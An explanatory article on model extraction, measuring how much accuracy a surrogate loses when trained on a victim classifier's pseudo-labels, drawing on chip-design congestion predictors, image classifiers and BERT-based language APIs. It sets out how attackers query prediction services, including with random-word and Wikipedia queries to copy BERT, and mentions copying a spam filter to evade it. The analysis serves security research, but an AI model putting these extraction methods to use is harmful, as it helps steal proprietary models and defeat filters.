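# How much accuracy is lost when a model is trained on another model's labels

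## What does it mean to train a model on another model's labels?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by kind of animal or emails into spam and not spam. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples. Each example pairs an input with a label that names its class, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the labels. A label that comes from measurement, simulation or human annotation is called a ground-truth label.

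Ground-truth labels tend to be expensive. A cheaper source is an existing classifier. Anyone who can send inputs to it can record its outputs and train a second model on them as if they were correct. Such machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels. Security researchers call the existing model the victim and the new one the surrogate, though *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "target model" and "substitute model". When the owner permits the copying, the two are usually called teacher and student.

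The victim makes mistakes, so some pseudo-labels are wrong, and the surrogate usually ends up somewhat less accurate than the victim. A 2022 experiment in chip design measured this loss directly. Wrong labels often cause only part of the loss, because the surrogate has also learned from fewer or less suitable examples than the victim, which would reduce its accuracy even if every label were correct.

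### The procedure

Model extraction means building a copy of a model by querying it and training on its answers. The typical setting is a commercial prediction service. A company keeps its model on its own servers, and customers send inputs over the internet, pay per query and see only the outputs. The copying then goes like this:

1. The attacker collects unlabelled inputs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, sort these by how close they are to the victim's training data: they may come from the same distribution, from the same subject area but another source, from an unrelated area, or from an image generator.
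2. The attacker sends each input to the victim.
3. The attacker stores each answer next to its input. The pairs now look like any other labelled dataset.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate on the pairs.
5. Someone tests the surrogate on held-out inputs, which neither model saw in training, against their ground-truth labels.

In the last step, the held-out inputs have to come from the victim's real task. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained a surrogate on 1,000 artificially generated pictures that a victim had labelled. The surrogate was 93.18% accurate on other generated pictures, but only 66.20% accurate on real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. An attacker who tested only on generated pictures would have badly overestimated the surrogate's accuracy on the real task.

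### Hard labels, soft labels and the training objective

Services differ in how much they reveal. A hard label is the single class that the victim ranks highest. A soft label is the full set of probabilities, one for each class. Both fit into the same training objective, the cross-entropy loss, which the training algorithm makes as small as it can:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ tₖ(xᵢ) log sₖ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n inputs, sₖ(xᵢ) is the surrogate's probability for class k, and tₖ(xᵢ) is the target for that class. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. With hard pseudo-labels, it is 1 for the victim's top class and 0 for the rest, so the loss on each input is −log of the surrogate's probability for the victim's top class. With soft labels, the target is the victim's probability for class k.

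Suppose the victim gives a photograph 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the half-trained surrogate gives it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the hard label, cat, the loss is −log 0.6, about 0.51, and it keeps falling until the surrogate puts all its probability on cat. With the soft label, the loss is about 0.83, and it reaches its minimum of about 0.80 when the surrogate reproduces 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the animal is really a dog, both kinds of label train the surrogate toward the wrong answer, because neither calculation uses the true label, though the soft label leaves some probability on dog.

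Soft labels carry extra information in another way too. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a handwritten 2 to which a network assigns a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The ratio tells a learner which digits this particular 2 resembles, but numbers so small barely affect the loss. Their remedy is a "temperature" T. A network computes a raw score zₖ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities, and with a temperature the formula is

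qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 flattens the distribution. At T = 2, the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Both models use the same high temperature while the student trains, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. Someone who sees only the teacher's final probabilities can get the same effect by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) did this with T = 1.5.

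### Why anyone does this

The first reason is the price of labels, though its strength depends on the task. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, calculated that commercial annotators would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. Some extraction methods use no real images and send the victim 20 million synthetic ones, which saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. At Google's minimum 2016 price of $0.50 per thousand queries, the attack would cost $10,000. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable images, however, breaks even at 80 cents a label. Extraction is therefore often a poor bargain for everyday photographs, but a better one for medical images, which only experts can label.

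The second reason is that the victim's training data are private. A hospital can't publish the health records behind a diagnostic model, and a company may not want to share the data it has gathered. Jagielski and colleagues experimented on a victim trained on a billion Instagram images. Outsiders couldn't obtain those images, but anyone with access to the model's predictions could still get some of the benefit of the images.

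Some attackers care little about the task itself. Someone who wants to get spam past a filter can copy the filter and study the copy to learn what the filter will do, including the mistakes it will make.

### Authorised uses and the origin of the terms

The term "pseudo-label" comes from *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013), a paper on semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Lee's network labelled the unlabelled inputs itself, treating the class with the highest predicted probability as the true one and recomputing these pseudo-labels at every update. The training loss was the loss on the true labels plus α times the loss on the pseudo-labels. Lee held α at zero at the start and then raised it gradually, because too much weight on the pseudo-labels disturbs learning from the true ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network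 with 100 labelled examples had an error rate of 21.89%, and adding pseudo-labels for the remaining images reduced it to 16.15%. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier "self-training" methods, from 1995 and 2000, based on the same idea, and uses "pseudo-label" broadly enough to cover soft labels and labels from a second model.

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton and colleagues, who wanted to shrink their own models. A large network, or several networks with averaged predictions, can be too slow to serve millions of users, and a small network trained on the large one's outputs takes less computation to run. They credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that this kind of compression works. In the MNIST experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller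 network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels.

Research on extracting models through prediction services starts with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). Earlier attacks had targeted simple models, and Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, trace the line back to Lowd and Meek's work on linear classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had set up themselves on Amazon's and BigML's commercial platforms. Their most efficient attacks involved no training on pseudo-labels. In logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, each returned probability gives one equation in the model's unknown parameters, so an attacker with enough answers can solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and 70 seconds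 to duplicate a digit classifier on Amazon. Large neural networks are harder to extract this way, so most later attacks on them train a surrogate.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can be graded on accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which its answer matches the ground truth. Fidelity, also called agreement, is the share on which its answer matches the victim's, right or wrong. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict whenever the victim is imperfect, because fidelity requires repeating the victim's errors and accuracy requires avoiding them.

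Take ten photographs, each of a cat (C) or a dog (D), and two invented surrogates of the same victim:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | | |
| Victim | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | 80% | |
| Surrogate A | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | 90% | 70% |
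| Surrogate B | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | 70% | 90% |

The victim gets the last two photographs wrong, and both surrogates get the first photograph wrong. Surrogate A gets the last two right, which raises its accuracy but lowers its fidelity, while surrogate B repeats the victim's errors. Someone who wants a working pet classifier would be better off with A, but the spammer described a few paragraphs ago, who is copying a filter, would want a surrogate like B.

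A surrogate's fidelity limits how far its accuracy can be from the victim's. Their accuracies can differ only because of inputs on which the two models give different answers, so the gap is at most 100% minus the fidelity. A surrogate with 98% fidelity is within two percentage points of the victim's accuracy. Equal accuracy doesn't imply high fidelity, because the two models can make different mistakes.

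Real surrogates can behave like A. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Oliynyk and colleagues trained a surrogate on 45,000 hard labels from a victim of the same design with 93.61% accuracy. The surrogate reached 96.67% accuracy but only 93.50% fidelity. It had an advantage because its training started from a network already trained on a much larger image collection, while the victim was trained from scratch.

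In older results, "accuracy" can mean fidelity. For example, the "extraction accuracy" that Tramèr and colleagues report is how often the copy agrees with the victim, so a figure near 100% doesn't mean the copy is right nearly 100% of the time.

### Shortfall and label penalty

The most obvious measure of the accuracy a surrogate has lost is its shortfall, the victim's accuracy minus the surrogate's. Shafran and colleagues grade attacks this way, which is sensible for an attacker because it shows how much worse the copy is than the original. But the shortfall is nearly useless on its own for measuring the harm done by pseudo-labels, because it also depends on the choice of inputs, their number, and the surrogate's architecture (the size and layout of its network).

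To isolate the labels one needs a third model. This reference model has the same architecture as the surrogate and learns from the same inputs by the same training method, but with ground-truth labels. The label penalty is the reference model's accuracy minus the surrogate's. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

shortfall = (victim − reference) + (reference − surrogate)

The second bracket is the label penalty. The first contains everything else. Two invented experiments show how far apart the quantities can be:

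| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Reference model's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Surrogate's accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Shortfall from the victim | 15 points | 1 point |
| Label penalty | 0 points | 6 points |

In the first experiment, the victim was trained on 50,000 photographs and the surrogate on 5,000. The surrogate is much less accurate than the victim, but true labels for the same 5,000 photographs would have done no better, so the attacker needs more photographs. In the second experiment, the surrogate has a better architecture than the victim and could have reached 90% accuracy, but learning from the victim's mistakes kept it below that. The second attack looks almost free of loss if we measure only how far the surrogate's accuracy falls short of the victim's.

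The first pattern occurs in practice. Jagielski and colleagues used the Instagram-trained victim to label ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. They counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the model's top five, which made the victim 97.2% accurate. A smaller network reached 93.00% when trained on the victim's soft labels, a shortfall of 4.2 points, and 92.45% when trained on ImageNet's own labels. The label penalty was −0.55 points, so the victim's labels were slightly better to learn from than the official ones. With only a tenth of the images, the shortfall grew to about 14.5 points, but accuracy was still 0.85 points higher with the victim's labels than with ImageNet's.

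Differences of half a point may be due to chance, because training is partly random. In a separate test on small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the surrogate the victim's exact training set-up and even the same random starting values, yet the two models agreed on only 93.7% of test images. Such disagreements don't always cancel out in the accuracy figures, so a tiny label penalty from a single pair of models could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the ImageNet result, because training on the victim's labels gave higher accuracy in all four comparisons, across two architectures and two amounts of data.

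A label penalty is also harder to measure than a shortfall, because it requires ground-truth labels for every training input. A real attacker queries the victim because those labels are missing, so the figures come from researchers who have the true labels and set them aside for the experiment.

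## How much accuracy was lost in the chip-design experiment?

In chip design, computing a single true label can take hours or days, so it is very tempting to have an existing model do the labelling. In *The Dark Side*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) trained one model, the victim, on true labels and another, the surrogate, on the victim's answers. They scored both on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The victim scored 0.806 and the surrogate 0.796, a loss of 0.010, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that loss came from the labels.

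### Predicting congestion

A digital chip consists of thousands or millions of small circuits, called cells, and the wires between them. Design software turns an engineer's description of the chip into a list of cells and connections, then gives every cell a position (placement), and then draws the wires (routing). The layout is congested where the connections need more room than that part of the chip has, and the engineers may have to change the placement. Without a congestion predictor, they learn about the problem only after the software has started routing, which is slow.

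A congestion predictor is a neural network that estimates where congestion will occur from the placement alone. Its input is a stack of maps that divide the layout into a grid of tiles. *Advancing ML for EDA* (Chang, 2025), a dissertation on machine learning for electronic design automation, lists typical maps. Some show the density of cells, or of the pins where wires attach. Another estimates wire density by spreading the wire each connection needs evenly over the rectangle around its pins. The network gives each tile a score, and the true label is a map with a 1 for each congested tile and a 0 for the rest.

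If congestion is rare, a network that labels every tile clear will be right most of the time, even though it never detects congestion. Researchers in this field therefore use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen congested tile higher than a randomly chosen clear one. An AUC of 0.806 means that the network ranks about 81 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

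### What a true label costs

Xie and colleagues estimate that a design with more than a million logic gates easily takes more than a day to go from description to finished layout. Producing a thousand labelled examples of that size would take dozens of machines months. The work also requires licences for commercial software and engineers who know how to produce realistic layouts.

*Rethink before Releasing your Model* (Chang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same group, reports measured times for a smaller circuit with 100,000 connections. Routing it with a commercial tool took 2.22 hours. A trained model predicted the result in 0.03 seconds, about 270,000 times faster.

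These figures somewhat overstate what an attacker saves. The predictor takes a finished placement as input, so the attacker still has to run the earlier design steps, and pay for the software that performs them, before querying the victim. The pseudo-label replaces only the routing. Even so, the attacker saves far more than with everyday photographs, which people can label for a few cents each.

### The data and the four models

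The dataset contains 74 circuit designs from four public benchmark collections, published between 1989 and 2015. Xie and colleagues ran the design software on each circuit many times with different settings, which gave 7,131 placements, or about 96 per circuit. They then divided the data into four parts with no overlap:

- 40% (about 2,850 placements) with true labels, for training the victim
- 40% without labels, for the attacker
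- 10% (about 710 placements) with true labels, also for the attacker
- 10% for testing

Xie and colleagues expected companies to sell such predictors as a cloud service, and they built a victim model to stand in for one. They also played the attacker, sending the 40% of unlabelled placements to the victim and training a surrogate on its answers, or pseudo-labels. For comparison, they trained a baseline on only the attacker's 10% of true labels, to show what the attacker could have managed without the victim. They trained a fourth model on both the pseudo-labels and the 10% of true labels.

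| Model | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 40%, true labels | 0.806 |
| Baseline | 10%, true labels | 0.765 |
| Surrogate | another 40%, pseudo-labels | 0.796 |
| Mixed model | the surrogate's 40% with pseudo-labels, plus the baseline's 10% with true labels | 0.811 |

The surrogate's score is 0.796, which is 0.010 below the victim's 0.806. The surrogate ranks about 20 of every 100 pairs of tiles wrongly, compared with about 19 for the victim, so it makes roughly 5% more ranking errors.

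The baseline's AUC is 0.041 below the victim's, and the surrogate's is 0.031 above the baseline's. The surrogate therefore closed about 76% of the gap, though the exact share could be anywhere from 73% to 78% because the published AUCs have only three decimals. An attacker with 710 true labels and no money for more would do better with 2,850 pseudo-labels. But the surrogate had four times as many placements as the baseline, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label type.

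The mixed model scored 0.005 higher than the victim. Xie and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a small amount of labelled data can train a more accurate model than the one it copies. They call the attack "efficient and profitable".

### Why the label penalty is unknown

Measuring the label penalty would require a reference model trained on the attacker's 40% with true labels, and Xie and colleagues didn't train one. They could probably have done so with little extra work, because Pan, Chang and colleagues (2022) had labels for the same 7,131 placements in *Towards Collaborative Intelligence*. Those labels marked violations of layout rules instead of congestion, but the software has to route a layout before it can find these violations, and routing also reveals congestion.

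We can still guess that the label penalty was close to the whole shortfall, 0.010. The victim and the surrogate each learned from 40% of the data, so a reference model should score about as well as the victim if Xie and colleagues assigned placements to the two shares at random and used the same architecture for both models. The description of the experiment confirms neither assumption, because it doesn't give the architectures or explain how the placements were assigned. The equal shares still make this experiment more informative than the many extraction experiments in which the attacker has much less data than the victim.

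The mixed model doesn't settle the matter either, because it saw more data than the victim: about 3,570 placements against 2,850. Going from 10% to 40% of the data with true labels raised the AUC by 0.041, which is about 0.02 for each doubling. If that rate continued, a model trained on 50% of the data with true labels would reach about 0.813, slightly above the mixed model's 0.811. Two points are a poor basis for a curve, and gains usually shrink as data accumulate. Still, extra data could easily account for the mixed model's lead of 0.005. The victim's owner could collect another 10% of true labels as well, and might well be ahead again. (A surrogate can also beat its victim for other reasons, which a later section covers.)

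Xie and colleagues report only the AUC, so we also can't tell whether the surrogate repeats the victim's mistakes. In their guidelines for extraction experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity as well as accuracy.

### The split and the missing error bars

A typical circuit in the dataset has about 100 placements, each a different arrangement of the same cells and connections. Xie and colleagues don't say whether they kept the placements of one circuit together when they divided the data, and either choice causes a problem.

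If they shuffled all the placements, a circuit with 100 placements would have about 40 in the victim's training set, 40 in the attacker's and 10 in the test set. Their plot of the data shows that layouts of the same circuit are very close together, so the victim would have been labelling near-copies of layouts it had already learned. It would make fewer mistakes on these than on a competitor's new chip, so the measured loss would understate the loss in a real extraction. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by never putting the same circuit on both sides of the split.

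If Xie and colleagues did keep each circuit together, the test set would contain only about seven circuits, and scores vary widely from one circuit to another. In the same paper, a congestion model with an average score of 0.83 scored below 0.70 on a few designs. A hard circuit would lower the scores of both the victim and the surrogate, which helps the comparison, but it might not lower them equally.

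Results from Pan and colleagues give some idea of how much the effect can vary between circuits. They sorted the 74 circuits into nine groups and trained two different networks on the pooled training data. The networks averaged 0.83 and 0.81, but within single groups the difference ranged from 0.06 in favour of the first to 0.01 in favour of the second. A surrogate probably resembles its victim more than these two networks resembled each other. Even so, a gap of 0.010 on seven circuits could plausibly be 0.03, or zero, on another seven.

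The choice of training circuits can also change the score. In a separate experiment on rule violations, Xie and colleagues trained a model on medium-sized circuits, and it scored 71.3 out of 100 on large ones. When they added small circuits to the training data, the score on large circuits fell to 64.9. So if the victim and the attacker used different training circuits, some of the 0.010 difference may be due to that.

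Finally, the paper gives one AUC per model, with no repeated runs or error bars. Training is partly random, so without repeats we can't tell how often a difference of 0.010, or the mixed model's 0.005, would arise by chance. I would trust the baseline's rank, because its AUC differs from each of the other three models' by at least 0.031, but I would treat the order of those three as provisional.

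Even a well-made train-test split tests a model only on the kinds of layout the researchers collected. In *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, Holtz, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that small, valid changes to a layout can make recent congestion predictors fail, and they call for more careful testing than a train-test split provides.

### A larger loss on unfamiliar circuits

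Chang and colleagues returned to the same 74 circuits in 2023 with a stricter set-up. The victim used two of the benchmark collections and the attacker used the other two, so they shared no circuits. The victim had 4,900 placements and the attacker 2,100, and each used 80% of its placements for training. The victim returned only a 0 or a 1 for each tile. In the 2022 experiment it probably returned scores, since Xie and colleagues recommend in the journal version of their paper that services switch from scores to 0/1 answers to make copying harder.

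Chang and colleagues used one architecture for the victim and another for the surrogate, then swapped them. They tested every model on the attacker's circuits, because those are the designs an attacker wants the model to work on.

| | Victim | Surrogate, all pseudo-labels | Surrogate, selected pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing | 0.892 | 0.852 | 0.880 |
| Architectures swapped | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.875 |

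The surrogate trained on all the pseudo-labels, which is the closest match to the 2022 surrogate, scored 0.040 below the victim in the first pairing and 0.038 below in the second. The average loss, 0.039, is about four times the loss in the 2022 experiment. Each architecture served once as victim and once as surrogate, so any advantage of one over the other cancels in this average. Chang and colleagues also give separate figures for four circuits. In both pairings, the surrogate scored below the victim on all four, by between 0.019 and 0.053.

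The follow-up therefore confirms that a surrogate trained only on pseudo-labels loses accuracy, but not that the loss is as small as 0.010. The unfamiliar circuits are a likely reason for the difference, because a victim makes more mistakes on circuits unlike those it learned from. But the attacker also had less than half as much training data as the victim and received less information per query. Chang and colleagues suggest both wrong pseudo-labels and the smaller dataset as causes. Like the earlier paper, theirs has no reference model trained on true labels for the attacker's placements, so it can't separate the effects of these two causes.

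Their last column gives the results of training only on the pseudo-labels they expected to be most reliable. To select these, they ran a first surrogate ten times on each placement, each time with a random 20% of its units switched off, and measured how much its predictions varied. They then trained a new surrogate on the 40% of placements with the least variation. Discarding the other 60% raised the AUC by 0.028 in one pairing and 0.042 in the other. Less data would normally lower the AUC, so wrong labels on the discarded placements had probably reduced it noticeably. However, the selection may also have changed the mix of circuits, which can affect the score by itself.

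In the second pairing, the surrogate trained on the selected pseudo-labels scored 0.004 higher than its victim. Chang and colleagues think this may be because the test circuits came from the attacker's collections, which the victim had never seen. The result differs from the mixed model's in 2022 because this attacker had no true labels.

Chang and colleagues say they averaged five runs to remove the effects of randomness in a separate experiment, in which the attacker could send only 50 to 400 placements to the victim. They don't mention repeated runs for the results in the table above, but a gap of 0.04 in both pairings is much harder to attribute to chance than a single gap of 0.010.

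Chang's dissertation includes the same attack, with the same two pairs of architectures. All of these measurements come from one research group and one set of 74 circuits. Pan and colleagues describe most public benchmark circuits as outdated or oversimplified, so the loss could be considerably larger on a current commercial chip.

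## Does the loss come from the labels or from the inputs?

A surrogate can be less accurate than its victim because the victim mislabelled some training inputs, because those inputs don't resemble the real task, or because there are too few of them. The chip-design experiments couldn't separate these causes. Experiments on photographs and text can come closer to separating them, because standard datasets include true labels. In these experiments, when a surrogate is trained on the victim's own training data, using the victim's labels instead of the true ones barely lowers its accuracy. A surrogate trained on inputs from elsewhere can be anywhere from about 2 to more than 50 points less accurate than the victim.

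### Changing only the labels

Shafran and colleagues trained surrogates on a random share of a victim's training inputs, using the true labels, the victim's hard labels or its soft labels, and repeated this with larger shares. One victim classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The other did a language task called MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This victim was a version of BERT, a language model that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text and needs only a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, for each new task.

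With soft labels, the surrogates reached these accuracies:

| Task | 10% of the inputs | 50% of the inputs | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.21% | 92.09% | 95.54% |
| MNLI | 77.85% | 81.94% | 83.64% |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate trained on a tenth of the inputs was 16.3 points less accurate than the victim. It was less accurate because it had learned from 5,000 photographs instead of 50,000, and true labels would not have helped. The victim's hard labels gave about the same accuracy as true ones. Its soft labels were better than both by about 4 points when inputs were scarce, and no better when they were plentiful. Shafran and colleagues call the victim a "labeling oracle", meaning that it saves the attacker the cost of annotators but provides little other benefit.

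Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, got the same result in reading comprehension. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, where each answer is a phrase from the passage. Answers are usually scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the true answer. The model they copied, the larger version of BERT, scored 90.6. They trained QANet, a much smaller network with no earlier training on text, on the original SQuAD questions. It scored 79.6 with the true answers and 79.5 with BERT's. A version without ready-made word representations scored 70.6 with the true answers and 70.3 with BERT's.

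The better QANet's shortfall of 11.1 points therefore consists of 0.1 points from the labels and 11.0 points from everything else. The network was too weak to match BERT regardless of who supplied the answers.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues had three CIFAR-10 victims, with accuracies of 91.76%, 93.61% and 97.14%, label the same 45,000 training photographs. They then trained a surrogate on each set of hard labels. The ResNet-18 surrogates reached accuracies of 95.28%, 95.29% and 95.39%, a range of only 0.11 points, even though the weakest victim makes almost three times as many mistakes on new photographs as the strongest. With each of two other surrogate architectures, the three accuracies were also within 0.4 points of each other.

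### Why these results are a best case

In all three experiments, the victim labelled its own training data. Neural networks usually fit nearly all the labels they train on, so the victim's pseudo-labels were almost identical to the true labels, which left hardly any difference to measure.

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned five victim models on SQuAD with identical settings except for the random seed, and each scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. Agreement between pairs of these models averaged 96.9 F1 on the training questions and 90.4 F1 on new questions from the same source.

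An attacker rarely has the victim model's training data. Shafran and colleagues suggest that new data from the same distribution could work as well, but they didn't test it. On such data, their CIFAR-10 victim would mislabel about 4.5% of photographs and their MNLI victim about 16.4% of sentence pairs, so the suggestion is plausible for CIFAR-10 but less obvious for MNLI.

A more recent result has the same limitation. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied a model that works on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as research papers that cite each other. The victim turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of short class descriptions such as "a paper about deep learning", and picks the closest. The surrogate learned to reproduce the victim's embeddings.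 Across seven datasets, its accuracy was on average only 0.15 percentage points below the victim's, and its training took 0.07% as long.

That is a tiny loss, but the attacker had two advantages. An embedding gives the attacker far more information than a class or a set of class probabilities. In the scenario where the attacker copies the whole model, they can also query it with the same graphs its owner used for training, though without the private text descriptions.

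### New pictures of the same classes

One experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues comes close to testing inputs that are new to the victim. They gave their three victims 45,000 images from CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and 45,000 made by an image generator. The surrogate was again ResNet-18, and the table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images.

| Surrogate's training pictures | Labels from the weakest victim (91.76%) | Labels from the middle victim (93.61%) | Labels from the strongest victim (97.14%) |
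|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.28% | 95.29% | 95.39% |
| CINIC-10 | 87.59% | 89.43% | 91.44% |
| Generated | 78.88% | 77.10% | 73.81% |

With CINIC-10, a better victim produced a better copy. The strongest victim's copy was 3.9 points more accurate than the weakest victim's. This difference most likely comes from the labels, because the pictures, their number and the surrogate's architecture stayed the same. The weakest victim's copy lost 7.7 points compared with training on CIFAR-10, and the strongest victim's labels recovered about half of that. So at least half of this loss was probably due to wrong labels, and the rest to the pictures and the strongest victim's own mistakes.

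The victim models probably mislabelled many of these pictures. The surrogates matched the true labels on only 67% to 78% of the CINIC-10 pictures held back from training.

The estimate of one half is rough because it treats the strongest victim's labels as if they were the true ones. That victim and the surrogate also both started from networks trained on ImageNet, which may have made the victim's labels easier for the surrogate to learn. And CINIC-10 isn't entirely new material, since it combines CIFAR-10 photographs with shrunken ones from ImageNet.

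The result was the opposite with generated pictures. The three victims classified 88%, 91% and 97% of held-out generated pictures correctly, but the copy trained on the most accurate labels was the least accurate. It was 97.74% accurate on other generated pictures and only 73.81% accurate on real photographs, a loss of 21.6 points compared with training on CIFAR-10. Correcting the 3% of its labels that were wrong could hardly have recovered much of that, so the loss came mainly from the inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the generated pictures were too simple to teach the real task.

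### Pictures of something else

An attacker may have no pictures of the right classes at all. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a 95.5% accurate CIFAR-10 victim by querying it with three other collections:

| Query pictures | Surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of 100 other classes) | 93.5% | 2.0 points |
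| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 66.6% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% | 58.3 points |

CIFAR-100 works so well because its images come from the same pool as CIFAR-10's, and some of its classes are similar, such as other kinds of truck. To vary the distance from CIFAR-10 more gradually, Truong and colleagues blended each CIFAR-10 picture x with a picture y from SVHN or MNIST, using (1 − λ)x + λy as the query. The surrogate's accuracy fell as λ rose from 0 to 1.

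A network can learn something about cats and trucks from pictures of house numbers. Shafran and colleagues explain this with a simple victim that sorts points on a plane by which side of the line y = αx they fall on. Suppose that real inputs all have x between 20 and 80. An attacker who only queries points with x below 20 can still work out α, because the same line runs through both regions. If the victim's boundary bends outside the real region, the surrogate learns about the bends from those queries and nothing about the boundary between real inputs. A neural network's behaviour on strange inputs is related to its behaviour on real ones, but less neatly than in the single-line example.

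The loss also depends on the task. When Truong and colleagues attacked a victim model that reads SVHN house numbers, they trained a surrogate to more than 84% accuracy using only random noise as queries. They think this worked because telling digits apart is simpler than classifying CIFAR-10 images.

An attack on a medical image classifier shows how bad the loss can get. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Wang and Luan (2026), describes the attack. The classifier worked on images from PathMNIST, a medical collection. The experimenters queried it with everyday photographs from TinyImageNet and images from TissueMNIST, a different medical collection. The classifier was 85.72% accurate, down from 93.64% because the experimenters had deliberately corrupted its training data at an earlier stage.

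Wang and Luan give the copy's accuracy as 37.06% with soft labels and 40.15% with hard labels in their text, but as 34.69% and 36.32% in their table. The table's figures are perhaps more likely to be right, because 36.32% appears again in the next stage of the experiment. The shortfall is between 46 and 51 points. There is no surrogate trained on PathMNIST images for comparison, but the unsuitable queries are the obvious explanation for it.

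### Wikipedia sentences and random words

With text, queries can be much stranger and still produce a good copy. Krishna and colleagues attacked four BERT models without any real examples of the tasks. Some of their queries started from Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs, and others were strings of random words from a Wikipedia vocabulary.

For tasks with two-part inputs, the attackers built the second part from the first. For MNLI, they copied the first sentence and replaced three words at random. For SQuAD, they made a question from words in the passage, with a word such as "what" at the front and a question mark at the end. One of the random MNLI queries began "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come". The victim model was 99.89% confident that the second sentence of this query contradicted the first.

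| Task | Victim | Surrogate, Wikipedia queries | Surrogate, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (is a sentence positive or negative?) | 93.1% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| MNLI | 85.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| SQuAD | 90.6 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 79.1 F1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 76.1% | 66.8% | training failed |

Each surrogate had as many training examples as its victim, and both started from the same version of BERT, so neither the amount of data nor the architecture explains the gaps. When the surrogates trained on Wikipedia text saw only the victim's chosen label, not its probabilities, they lost only a further 0.1 points on SST2, 0.7 on MNLI and 0.8 on BoolQ.

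The BoolQ copy is worse than its accuracy suggests, because always giving the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time. The victim model beats that baseline by 14 points, while the copy beats it by fewer than 5.

Krishna and colleagues also changed one part of the queries at a time. For SQuAD, they report how often a model's answer exactly matches the true one:

| Passages | Questions | Exact matches |
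|---|---|---|
| Original | Original, with true answers | 83.9% |
| Original | Nonsense | 78.1% |
| Wikipedia | Nonsense | 77.1% |
| Random words | Nonsense | 68.5% |

Replacing the real questions with nonsense lowered the score by 5.8 points, while replacing the original passages with other Wikipedia passages lowered it by only 1 more. Scrambling the passages took off another 8.6. Removing the opening question word and the question mark lowered the score with Wikipedia passages from 77.1% to 69.6%, almost as large a drop as scrambling caused.

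On MNLI, the mix of labels seems to matter more than whether the sentences make sense. When the attackers paired two unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the surrogate was 52.0% accurate. The victim almost always answers "neutral" or "contradiction" when two sentences share few words, so the surrogate had hardly any examples of the first sentence implying the second. Using a copy of the first sentence with three words changed as the second sentence gave a more balanced mix of labels and an accuracy of 76.0%. Strings of random words from MNLI's vocabulary did slightly better than the best Wikipedia queries, at 78.1% against 77.8%.

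### What is the right answer to a meaningless question?

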